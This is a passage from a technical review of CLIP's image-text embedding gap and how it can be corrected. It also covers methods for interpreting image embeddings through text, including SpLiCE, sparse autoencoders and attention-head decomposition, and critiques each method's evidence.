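Fitting a map from image embeddings to caption embeddings requires at least as many image-caption pairs as dimensions, and in practice many more, because the difference between an image and its caption is noisy. The best map predicts the average caption embedding for each image, so it shrinks whatever captions mention only occasionally. If captions rarely describe the background, for example, the mapped embeddings will contain little information about it, even though the original embeddings still do. Someone checking whether an attribute is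 recoverable should therefore test the embeddings that the final system will use.

The projection that Yi and colleagues propose is a more restricted linear method. They estimate the directions in which both modalities vary, project every embedding onto them with a matrix $P_C$, and rescale:

$$x' = \frac{P_C x}{\lVert P_C x\rVert}, \qquad t' = \frac{P_C t}{\lVert P_C t\rVert}$$

On COCO they estimated 212 shared dimensions. Their theory implies that the projection should align matching pairs perfectly, but accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.6 points on all three datasets they tested. They attribute this to CLIP's images and texts having different neighbours, which violates an assumption of the theory. The projection also discards any direction in which only images vary, so it loses any part of an attribute that lies along such a direction.

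### Retraining

The most expensive correction changes the encoders by adding terms to the contrastive loss $L$. For example,

$$L' = L + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i - t_i\rVert^2 + \mu \log \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{-2\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}$$

pulls matching pairs together and spreads all $M$ embeddings $z$, of both modalities, over the sphere. This requires image-caption pairs and enough computing power to train the model. It also produces a new space, so concept directions, thresholds and concept dictionaries from the old model have to be rebuilt.

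Sato and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. CLIPRefine continues training an existing CLIP model, while AlignCLIP trains a model from scratch with a loss that separates embeddings within each modality. Both reduced the gap while maintaining or improving average accuracy. On Caltech101, CLIPRefine raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.1%. The comparison with AlignCLIP is less informative because AlignCLIP uses a different image encoder.

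TEVI freezes the image encoder and trains a smaller network to edit the image embedding so that it keeps only what a given caption describes. It also fine-tunes the text encoder. Retrieval improved when Mahajan and colleagues used TEVI to rerank the original model's candidates. But TEVI gives an image a different embedding for each caption, so there is no single set of image embeddings in which to measure a concept direction.

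### Which tasks depend on the correction

Subtracting a fixed vector $h$, such as a constant gap, from all image embeddings moves the threshold along a text direction but doesn't change the order of the images. A linear probe learns its own threshold, so the shift doesn't change what it can predict. Rescaling the shifted image embeddings to unit length divides each image's score by a different length, $\lVert x-h\rVert$. This can change the order of the images, but not which prompt scores highest for a given image. Rescaling prompts after shifting them can also change which prompt scores highest.

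Searching a mixed collection of images and texts is different, because it compares image-text cosines with text-text cosines. Two unrelated captions typically have a higher cosine than an image and its own caption, so an irrelevant text will often outrank the right image. Li and colleagues give the example of a search for "Mountain Fuji" that ranks the sentence "this is a great paper" above a photograph of the mountain.

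To isolate this effect, they took a text search benchmark and replaced a growing share of the documents with screenshots of the same text. Search quality (NDCG@10, which rates the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.22 with no screenshots to 0.02 with 99% screenshots, because the few remaining text documents took the top places in every list. When all the documents were screenshots, it rose to 0.36. Giving every screenshot a score of zero closely reproduced the curve, which supports their explanation. Centring flattened the curve, and it raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 percentage points on their benchmark of mixed collections.

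Rebuilding an image embedding from word embeddings, as SpLiCE does, also depends heavily on the correction. Without centring, much of the fit would go toward reproducing the large constant part that all image embeddings share, and the chosen words would describe the particular picture less well.

### Robustness and hubness

Chowers and colleagues call the gap a bug because it makes predictions less stable. They define robustness as the probability that an embedding's nearest neighbour in the other modality stays the same when noise is added to that modality. If an image is at distance $r$ from the midpoint of two prompts, adding independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of the prompts changes the comparison between them by a random amount with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma r$. Closing the gap along a direction perpendicular to the prompts' difference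 reduces $r$ but leaves the image's margin unchanged, so the noise is less likely to reverse the decision.

Removing a perpendicular gap could make classification substantially more robust to noise. With the COCO averages for CLIP, it would shorten the distance from a typical image to the average text from 1.10 to 0.73. Noise that reversed a particular decision 10% of the time would then reverse it about 3% of the time. But this gain requires comparing embeddings by distance. With plain dot products, shifting the prompts adds the same amount to every class's score, with or without noise, so it affects neither accuracy nor robustness.

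In their experiments, robustness to random noise rose steadily across models as the gap closed, while accuracy stayed the same. Robustness to storing the embeddings at low precision also rose, but their setup probably exaggerates the practical benefit. They divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal steps, although no coordinate of a unit vector exceeds 1 in size, and a typical one in 512 dimensions is about 0.04. A narrower range would have reduced the error without closing the gap.

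Rewording a prompt is a more realistic disturbance, and can reduce a model's accuracy by over 6%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because rewording tends to move all the prompts in related ways. Closing the gap still improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images when the researchers replaced the correct answer with an alternative and drew new wrong answers at random. This test changes the questions themselves as well as their wording, so the result is weak evidence about rephrasing.

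Sato and colleagues found that shifting the image and text embeddings until their means matched lowered accuracy by an average of 15.1 points across ten datasets. They attribute the loss to hubness, where a few classes attract far too many predictions. Small shifts helped. At the best setting for each dataset, the correction fixed 3,487 predictions and made 1,556 correct ones wrong. At the worst setting, it fixed 5,238 and made 33,804 wrong, and five classes in each dataset received an average of 67% of these new errors.

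The bias term $-g\cdot t_c$ predicted which classes would become hubs, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of predictions per class. Subtracting it from the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy on most datasets. When the embeddings were centred after the shift, accuracy varied by only 0.2 points on average over all shift sizes, compared with 18.5 points without centring. A larger model, ViT-L/14, also lost accuracy from the shift, by 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet.

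A nearly perpendicular gap can still cause this much damage. Even if prompts vary as little along the gap as Zhang and colleagues found images do, the shift changes class scores by about 0.02 relative to one another. At CLIP's low temperature, that is enough to reverse many close decisions.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Chowers and colleagues remove the part of the gap vector that causes the class bias, while Sato and colleagues shift along the whole vector. The harm reported in earlier work also came from cruder corrections, such as dropping coordinates or moving along all of $g$. The hubness results concern classification with a fixed set of prompts, and Sato and colleagues say that closing the gap may still help retrieval. For CLIPRefine, they show only that accuracy tends to be lower when predictions are more concentrated, not that the concentration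 causes the loss.

### Are image-to-image similarities reliable?

CLIP's loss never compares two images, so some researchers doubt that the cosine between two image embeddings is a reliable measure of their similarity. According to *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026), Mistretta and colleagues argued in *Cross the Gap* (2025) that using the image encoder alone is far from optimal for finding similar images. Their evidence included poor retrieval on an easy dataset of cats and dogs. They proposed optimising a made-up word until a prompt containing it matched the query image, then searching with the prompt's embedding.

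Herzog and Wang repeated the test with DINO models, which learn from images alone. With image queries, retrieval quality (mean average precision, where 100 means that all relevant images come first) was 87.1 for CLIP, 81.8 for DINOv2 and 84.3 for DINOv3. CLIP scored 99.3 when the query was text. They conclude that the task is ambiguous when the query is an image, because a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog on the same sofa are similar in some respects. Another supposed sign of the problem, the overlap between same-class and different-class cosines, looked almost identical in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, although SigLIP 2's training also compares images with images.

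They also argue that image-text cosines determine image-image cosines. If the rows of $T$ are $d$ text embeddings and $s = Tx$ lists the cosines of an image embedding $x$ with them, then $x = T^{-1}s$, so $s$ determines $x$. This is correct if $T$ has an inverse, but distinct text embeddings alone do not guarantee one. Yi and colleagues found directions in which CLIP's texts do not vary, and several such directions would make $T$ non-invertible. Where texts vary only slightly, a small error in $s$ can become a large error in $x$. The argument also doesn't show that the resulting similarities are useful.

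Herzog and Wang got better results with a simpler method than optimising a made-up word. They embedded prompts for the ImageNet classes, kept the first half of the principal components, and projected image embeddings onto that subspace before comparing them. With CLIP ViT-B/32, average retrieval quality over 13 datasets was 41.6 for the original embeddings, 42.9 for the made-up words and 49.0 for the projection. The gain was nearly the same for SigLIP (5.6 points) and SigLIP 2 (5.8), so the projection does not seem to repair a fault specific to training on image-text pairs. It lowered quality by 2.3 points when the task was to match driving scenes by weather, and by 1.0 when it was to match them by time of day, because object names carry little information about either.

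Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't disprove the hypothesis. The screenshot experiment gives some reason to be cautious about similarities within a modality, since CLIP retrieved screenshots of documents more easily from text queries (0.36) than the same documents as text (0.22). For images, though, the evidence of a special fault in CLIP is weak. A cosine between whole image embeddings mixes object, background and style, so it is more useful to ask which of these the comparison should include.

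### Choosing a correction

Whether to correct for the gap depends on what the task compares. If it compares image-text scores only with one another, as in classification with fixed prompts or ranking images along a concept direction, the best default is to leave the embeddings unchanged. If the threshold is wrong, it is safer to adjust it using a few labelled images than using the size of the gap. Centring is a reasonable alternative when the classes are about equally common.

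Centring both modalities with means from the collection in use is a good choice when the task compares image-text scores with scores inside one modality, or builds image embeddings out of text embeddings. For comparing images with each other, a good choice is to project them onto text directions that describe the relevant content. The shift along $g'$ suits systems that compare by distance and have noisy or low-precision embeddings, if enough of the gap remains after the projection. Retraining makes sense mainly for people who are training a model anyway and can rebuild their directions afterwards.

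## Writing an image embedding as a sum of text-described directions

Decomposition rebuilds an image embedding as a weighted sum of vectors from a concept dictionary, and the words with the largest weights describe the picture. A concept direction measures a property that someone chose in advance, whereas decomposition can reveal an attribute that nobody thought to write a prompt for. Bhalla and colleagues' method, SpLiCE, uses a dictionary of ordinary words and needs no training.

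### How SpLiCE works

1. Choose a vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset. They dropped near-duplicates (cosine above 0.9) and phrases whose embedding is close to the average of their two words.
2. Embed the vocabulary and centre it. The resulting vectors are the columns of a matrix $C$.
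3. Embed the image and centre it with the mean image embedding of COCO to get $z$.
4. Find the non-negative weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w\,\ge\,0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

5. Read off the words whose weights are not zero.

The first term measures the error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. With $\lambda$ around 0.2 or 0.3, between 5 and 20 words have nonzero weights. To turn the weights back into an embedding, one rescales $Cw$ to length one, adds the image mean and rescales again.

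The weights are kept non-negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Putting "not" in front of a word doesn't produce its opposite either, since the embeddings of the word with and without "not" have an average cosine of 0.61 even after centring. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the fit improved slightly, but the chosen words matched human captions less well. They also decomposed the mean image embedding and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup", so subtracting the mean seems to remove little besides the information that the input is a photograph.

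They prove that an exact decomposition into a few words exists under five assumptions:

- Each picture contains only a few concepts.
- The encoders ignore everything else, such as lighting and camera orientation.
- Embeddings are linear in the concepts.
- An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.
- The vector for each concept is the embedding of its word.

Bhalla and colleagues don't claim these hold exactly. SpLiCE's output counts against the second, since it describes some photographs with "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

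### Why the weights are not unique

Take a space with two dimensions and three words, two of which are near-synonyms:

$$\text{"dog"} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{"puppy"} = (0.88,\ 0.47), \quad \text{"beach"} = (0,\ 1), \quad z = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

"Dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.88, so both would pass SpLiCE's filter for near-duplicates.

| Solution | "dog" | "puppy" | "beach" | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
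| Exact, with "dog" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Exact, with both | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Exact, with "puppy" | 0 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.16 |
| Best with $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The mixtures in the first three rows all rebuild the image embedding perfectly, as do infinitely many others. Both "dog" and "puppy" need only "beach" added to them, so the two mixtures have the same number of words. The penalty favours the one with "puppy" because its total weight is lower. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the weights shrink, but the rebuilt vector still has a cosine above 0.99 with the image embedding.

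"Puppy" is selected over "dog" because its vector is closer to that of "beach", and therefore to that of the image. This may have nothing to do with the dog's age. Anyone who took the weights literally would conclude that the picture shows a puppy and that "dog" doesn't apply. If the two words had identical embeddings, any split of the weight between them would be equally good, even with the penalty.

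With the full dictionary of 15,000 words in 512 dimensions, every image embedding has exact decompositions into word vectors, apart from any component in directions where the word embeddings don't vary. Requiring non-negative weights doesn't change this, because the centred word vectors add up to zero before rescaling, so the negative of any one of them is the sum of all the others. Enough words will therefore give a perfect fit whatever they mean, so only a good fit with few words is informative.

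### What a good reconstruction proves

At the sparsity levels people use, the rebuilt embedding is not very close to the original. Bhalla and colleagues found that its cosine with the original was often no higher than that of an embedding rebuilt from a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. Random vectors do well because there are so many to choose from. In 512 dimensions, the best of 15,000 typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with any given target, which accounts for 3% of the target's squared length. Twenty vectors chosen one after another account for over 40%, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.66. A cosine of about that size is therefore not evidence that the chosen words describe the image.

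Zero-shot accuracy does distinguish words from random vectors, which performed far worse. With 20 to 35 words per image, SpLiCE came close to the original embeddings on three of four datasets:

| Dataset | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC2007 | 92% | 83% |

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the meaning and discards noise, but high zero-shot accuracy shows only that it keeps what the class prompts can detect. A zero-shot classifier uses only that part of an image embedding. A sum of word embeddings is likely to preserve it better than a sum of random vectors would, because the same text encoder embeds both the words and the prompts. Linear probes for the CIFAR100 classes also lost little accuracy, falling from 97% to 95% with only three words per image, but object classes are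 what words describe best. The discarded part could still include visual signs of gender or age that text doesn't capture.

Accuracy also depends on which words are in the dictionary. Many ImageNet classes are animals whose names don't fit into two words, such as "red-breasted merganser". Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably, but this makes the result less impressive as an explanation because the dictionary then contains the answers.

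SpLiCE performed much worse in an independent test. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran it with its default settings on CLIP's ResNet-50 and averaged accuracy over two sets of classes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SpLiCE reached 39%, compared with 69% for plain CLIP. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, it reached 7%, compared with 47%. Missing bird names may explain the CUB result. The loss on ImageNet is harder to explain, though settings chosen for one model may not suit another. They also report that SpLiCE took 339 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for CLIP. The decomposition accounted for only 4.5 milliseconds, so most of the delay probably comes from the implementation.

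### Finding a bias in a dataset

Averaging the weights over many images summarises a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues did this for the "man" and "woman" classes of CIFAR100, a standard dataset of small labelled images. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for women. For men, the only clothing words in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partially undressed.

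An unexpected word can come from the images or from the model, and the word list alone doesn't show which, so checking the images is essential. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, SpLiCE returned "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images did contain purple flowers. For the "kimono" class it returned "doll", although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to an association in CLIP or in the captions it learned from.

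In the SpLiCE paper's user study, participants compared SpLiCE's words with those of two other methods on twenty ImageNet images. They rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to the images and more informative. The model had classified all twenty images correctly, so the study doesn't show whether the words help people understand errors.

### Learned dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Instead of choosing the vectors in advance, one can learn a dictionary of vectors that best reconstructs a collection of embeddings. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the two approaches, learned dictionaries did worse than words on zero-shot classification. They did slightly better than words only in text-to-image retrieval with more than 30 concepts per embedding.

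The usual way to learn a dictionary today is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses an embedding $x$ into a list of mostly zero activations $h$ and rebuilds it from them:

$$h = \max(0,\ Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dh$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise the error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while holding most activations at zero, either through a penalty like SpLiCE's or by keeping only the $k$ largest. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and a feature is a direction together with its activation. After training, this basic version decomposes an image with a single matrix multiplication, whereas SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for each image.

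The features come without names, so researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write down what they have in common. In a CLIP-style model, they can also compare the feature's direction with centred word embeddings and use the nearest word as its name. Either method can mislead, because the strongest examples may differ from the many inputs that activate the feature weakly, and the nearest word may still be far from the feature's direction.

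Learned dictionaries are not unique either. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting weights can give very different features with a similar error. They propose concept bottleneck models as a partial check. These are classifiers that first score an image on named concepts, and then predict its class from the scores. Both kinds of model combine a set of vectors $d_j$ with non-negative weights, and the vectors they can build form a concept cone:

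$$\left\{\sum_j w_j d_j \ :\ w_j \ge 0\right\}$$

The nonnegative combinations of SpLiCE's word vectors also form a cone. The autoencoder's decomposition is more plausible if its cone contains the vectors for human-labelled concepts and each of those vectors can be built from a few features.

Rocchi and colleagues tested this on three image models (ResNet-50, ViT and DINOv2), so their figures may not carry over to CLIP-style models. Their first measure, coverage, is the share of the labelled concepts' squared length that the autoencoder's features can rebuild. An autoencoder can score high on coverage without learning anything. With the ViT on ImageNet, an untrained one with random weights scored 0.91, while a trained one scored 0.01. The dictionaries had twice as many vectors as dimensions, and with that many random vectors there is a 50% chance that their non-negative combinations fill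 the entire space.

A better test was to predict the labelled concepts' activations from the autoencoder's activations. The trained autoencoder explained 76% of the variance in the concepts' activations, and the random one explained 20%. On CUB the difference was much smaller, at 81% and 71%, so random features can also preserve most of the information about named concepts. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

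### Shared and single-modality features

Sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP-style models often learn features that respond only to images or only to captions. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that a concept which both modalities really share should be equally strong in both. More precisely, the average squared activation of its feature, which they call energy, should be the same for images and captions. They encourage this by adding a term to the training loss:

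$$-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h(x_i)\cdot h(t_i)}{\lVert h(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert h(t_i)\rVert}$$

The term rewards the autoencoder for giving an image and its caption similar activations. Its weight $\beta$ is small, about $10^{-4}$, because large values produced useless features that were always active. On artificial data with known features, the term helped recover those features when the paper's assumption was true and made little difference otherwise.

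They trained this aligned autoencoder on a million embeddings from each of six models, with about 20 active features per embedding. They compared each feature's energy in images and captions to classify it as shared or single-modality. In CLIP ViT-B/32, shared features accounted for 4.2 times as much of the alignment between images and captions as single-modality features did. When the autoencoder was trained without the extra term, the ratio was 0.33.

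Single-modality features account for about a fifth of the alignment at a ratio of 4.2 and about two fifths at SigLIP 2's ratio of 1.5, so the abstract's claim that shared features carry the entire alignment signal is too strong. Part of the increase is built into the method, since the extra term directly rewards shared activations.

The evidence about the gap between image and text embeddings is more convincing. Within each modality, the strongest single-modality features pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, and were never active together. In effect, each embedding contained one of several slightly different copies of its modality's mean. The weaker single-modality features included ones for badly cropped images and for name-dropping in captions. Removing all the single-modality features from CLIP ViT-B/32 reduced the distance between the mean image and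 text embeddings from 0.72 to 0.04.

To test whether the removal made search worse, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured how often the right match came first in a search on LAION. They computed all the figures from embeddings that the autoencoder had rebuilt.

| Model | Rebuilt | Single-modality features removed | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.2% | 76.0% | 89.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.7% |
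| OpenCLIP | 95.2% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.7% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The removal did little harm in most models, but CLIP ViT-B/32 dropped 12 points. On COCO, all six models dropped between 3 and 10 points. Centring was at least as good as removal for search on both datasets, but it left image and text embeddings spread differently around the mean. Removing the features made the two distributions overlap much more.

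The division into shared and single-modality features also depends on the autoencoder. When an ordinary autoencoder that keeps the 20 largest activations was used, removing the single-modality features of CLIP ViT-B/32 lowered the score by only about 5 points. An autoencoder therefore gives one useful description of the space, and other descriptions may divide the features differently.

A practical use is to clean a text vector before adding it to an image embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues kept only the shared features of captions such as "is not red but blue" and added the result to the image embedding. This raised search scores on FashionIQ, a benchmark for modifying clothing searches with text, by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, but it made the edited embeddings more like those of real images. The accuracy of a simple distance-based classifier in telling the two apart fell from 86–99% to 61–77%.

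### Deleting words

If a word's weight represents its concept, setting the weight to zero should change only the predictions that depend on that concept. Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's descriptions of CelebA portraits. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. On Waterbirds, they deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and other phrases containing "forest". A linear probe's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% on waterbirds with a land background and fell from 98% to 97% on landbirds with a land background.

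These changes are in the direction the words suggest, but they don't show that the concept is gone, because near-synonyms and related words can also express it. In the three-word example, deleting "dog" would change nothing, since the solution describes the picture with "puppy" and "beach". Deleting gender would require a long list of words, including items of clothing that SpLiCE associates with men or women. Neither experiment compared these results with the effect of deleting unrelated words with similar weights.

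Ozdemir and colleagues did compare deletion with a random control, using their own method, EZPC. It splits the score of image $x$ for class $k$ into contributions from $m$ concepts:

$$x\cdot t_k \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} (a_j\cdot x)(a_j\cdot t_k)$$

Each direction $a_j$ starts as the embedding of a phrase such as "has feathers". Training then balances keeping the directions close to their phrases against reproducing CLIP's predictions. It raised accuracy on the 100-class subset of ImageNet from close to zero to 68.2%, compared with 69.3% for CLIP.

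Removing the ten largest contributions changed 16.9% of the predictions, whereas removing ten random ones changed 1.4%. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP uses these concepts to make its predictions. But ten random phrases are a weak control, because most of the 4,751 phrases contribute almost nothing to a given score. Removing the largest terms of a sum changes it the most, whatever their labels. A stronger test would be whether the new predictions fit the removed concept, for instance whether removing "a red head" changes the prediction from a cardinal to a bird without a red head.

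The labels may also be inaccurate. After training, the directions had an average cosine of 0.65 with their phrases, so a phrase accounts for only about 42% of its direction's squared length. The directions also became more similar to one another, with their average cosine rising from 0.69 to 0.75. Independent changes would have made them less similar, so training must have added much the same shift to most of them, and that shift has little to do with any particular phrase.

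When Ozdemir and colleagues trained only for agreement with CLIP's predictions, they matched CLIP's accuracy of 69.3%. Putting more weight on this goal also brought unrelated phrases into the explanations. This is expected because any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors reproduces every dot product exactly, whatever words are attached to the vectors, so accuracy is not evidence that the words describe them correctly.

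Their test of where concepts appear in an image is more convincing. For indigo buntings, which are blue birds, "a blue-gray body" was most active on the bird itself in 97% of images, compared with 2% for "a red face". However, the test covered only one species and two hand-picked phrases. Explanations for the cardinal included sensible phrases such as "a red head", but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

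### Do random words do as well?

A related method, DCLIP, uses a GPT model to describe each class and adds the descriptions to the prompts of a zero-shot classifier. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, and accuracy was just as good. The benefit of descriptions therefore doesn't have to come from their meaning. Averaging over varied prompts may be enough, much as averaging over templates helps. Adding a broad concept for the whole dataset could raise accuracy further, particularly where class names were generic or ambiguous, so meaning did matter in that respect.

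This result concerns prompts, so it doesn't directly contradict SpLiCE, whose words clearly outperformed random vectors in zero-shot classification. But random vectors are easier to beat than random words, whose embeddings come from the same text encoder as the class prompts. A test closer to the prompt experiment would rebuild the embeddings of holiday photographs from legal or chemical terms and measure how much accuracy remains. If much of it remained, the words that SpLiCE returns would be poor evidence of what the image embedding encodes.

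## Describing parts of the image encoder in text

SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders decompose the final image embedding. If the image encoder is a vision transformer, one can also split the embedding into contributions from different parts of the network, describe each part in words, and switch off the parts that add an unwanted attribute.

### The embedding as a sum

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and represents each one as a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and becomes the output. Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel, and each adds a weighted mix of information from the patches to the class token. In the second stage, a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. Both stages add their results to the existing vectors, so the final class token is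 its starting value plus everything the layers added.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this property to divide up CLIP's image embeddings. A linear map $P$ carries the class token into the shared space, and mapping a sum is the same as summing the mapped parts. Before the model scales it to length one, the embedding is

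$$x = c_0 + \sum_l m_l + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_{i,l,h}\,P\,W_{l,h}\,z_{i,l}$$

Here $c_0$ comes from the starting value, $m_l$ from the MLP in layer $l$, and $c_{i,l,h}$ from what head $h$ in layer $l$ takes from patch $i$. The attention weight $\alpha$ sets how much the head takes, and the matrix $W$ determines which information it takes from the patch's vector $z$. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over patches gives one head's contribution, and summing it over layers and heads gives one patch's contribution.

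Each term is a vector in the shared space, so one can compare it with text. The score $d\cdot x$ along a concept direction is the sum of the terms' scores, so one can see how much of a man-woman score comes from each head or patch. Gandelsman and colleagues used the patch scores for a class name to separate objects from their backgrounds. They classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested.

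Before applying $P$, the model divides the class token by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which is a nonlinear step. The decomposition fixes the standard deviation at its value from the original run, so it is exact for that run but only approximate once someone changes a part.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts of the image encoder matter by replacing a part's contribution with its average over many images, a method called mean-ablation. Mean-ablating all the MLPs of a ViT-L/14 model lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Mean-ablating every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. Those last four layers have 64 heads in total, few enough to study one by one.

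### TextSpan

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues developed, describes one head at a time:

1. Run a set of images through the model and record the head's contribution for each.
2. Embed a large pool of candidate descriptions and project them onto the subspace that the head's outputs span.
3. Compute the dot product of each description with every output, and pick the description for which it varies most across images.
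4. Subtract the component along this description from all the outputs and all the other descriptions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough descriptions.

For example, suppose a head's outputs have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the pool contains "red" $(1, 0)$, "crimson" $(0.9, 0.44)$ and "beach" $(0, 1)$. The variances are 4 for "red", 3.4 for "crimson" and 1 for "beach", so TextSpan picks "red" first. Subtracting the "red" direction from "crimson" leaves $(0, 0.44)$, with a variance of only 0.19, so "beach" comes second. Without "beach" in the pool, "crimson" would have come second, even though what remains of it has nothing to do with redness. Later descriptions are therefore less reliable than the first few.

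The pool contained 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. With 60 descriptions per head and everything outside the last four attention layers mean-ablated, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because each head writes to a subspace of only about 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 sentences would span most of it after projection. Stronger evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences did better than common words or random vectors at every number of descriptions tested, from 10 upwards.

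### Specialised heads

Many heads got descriptions with an obvious theme. In the examples below, L22H11 means head 11 in layer 22, and the last layer is layer 23.

| Head | Theme | Examples of top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| L22H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| L22H2 | Type of location | "Urban park greenery", "Urban subway station" |
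| L21H11 | Geography | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L23H10 | Number of objects | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

Such heads let users choose which property to compare images by. Ranking images by the dot product of their colour-head outputs finds pictures with similar colours, and doing the same with the counting head finds pictures with the same number of objects. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), later work that characterised heads by the geometry of their outputs also found letter-reading heads in the late layers.

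### Removing the background heads

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the classifier. They marked by hand every head whose descriptions were about geography or type of location, then mean-ablated those heads and left the prompts unchanged. As a control, they ablated ten random heads in each of five attempts and reported the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
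|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Random heads removed | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land, while the other two groups changed by about a percentage point or less. One would expect this pattern if the ablation removed background information. The labels were less useful in ViT-H/14, where the worst group remained below chance and accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

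The random control matters because removing heads can help for unrelated reasons. Removing ten random heads raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 by as much as ten points. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that ablating a single head could raise average recall in retrieval by up to 1.2%.

### Single neurons

The MLPs contain thousands of neurons, and their direct contributions to the embedding are close to constant. They still matter, because later attention heads pick up what they write. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore followed each neuron's output through the later heads to the embedding. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at patch $i$ and output vector $w_n$, its second-order effect is

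$$\phi_n = \sum_{l'>l}\ \sum_{h,i} p_i\,\alpha_{i,l',h}\; P\,W_{l',h}\,w_n$$

For each neuron in CLIP ViT-B/32, this effect was significant on less than 2% of images. Replacing the neuron's effect with a single direction, multiplied by a strength that depends on the image, caused little loss of accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues then wrote each direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings, much as SpLiCE does for images, but allowed negative weights.

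Most neurons represented several unrelated things. One neuron's descriptions mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds, and its nearest common words included "yacht" and "cabriolet". Matching the model's original accuracy required about 128 descriptions per neuron. That is too many to read as an explanation and, as with SpLiCE, enough to give a good fit whatever the words mean.

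Predicting CLIP's mistakes is a better test of the descriptions. To make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, the researchers collected words that the relevant neurons associate with deer, excluded synonyms of "deer", and had an image generator draw dogs together with the things those words name. CLIP misclassified 23 of 100 such pictures, compared with at most 6 for three other ways of choosing the words. In four other tasks, it misclassified only 5% to 8% of the pictures, though this was still more than with the alternatives. The descriptions therefore contain information about the neurons, but any single word poorly predicts what the model will do.

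### Descriptions from the weights alone

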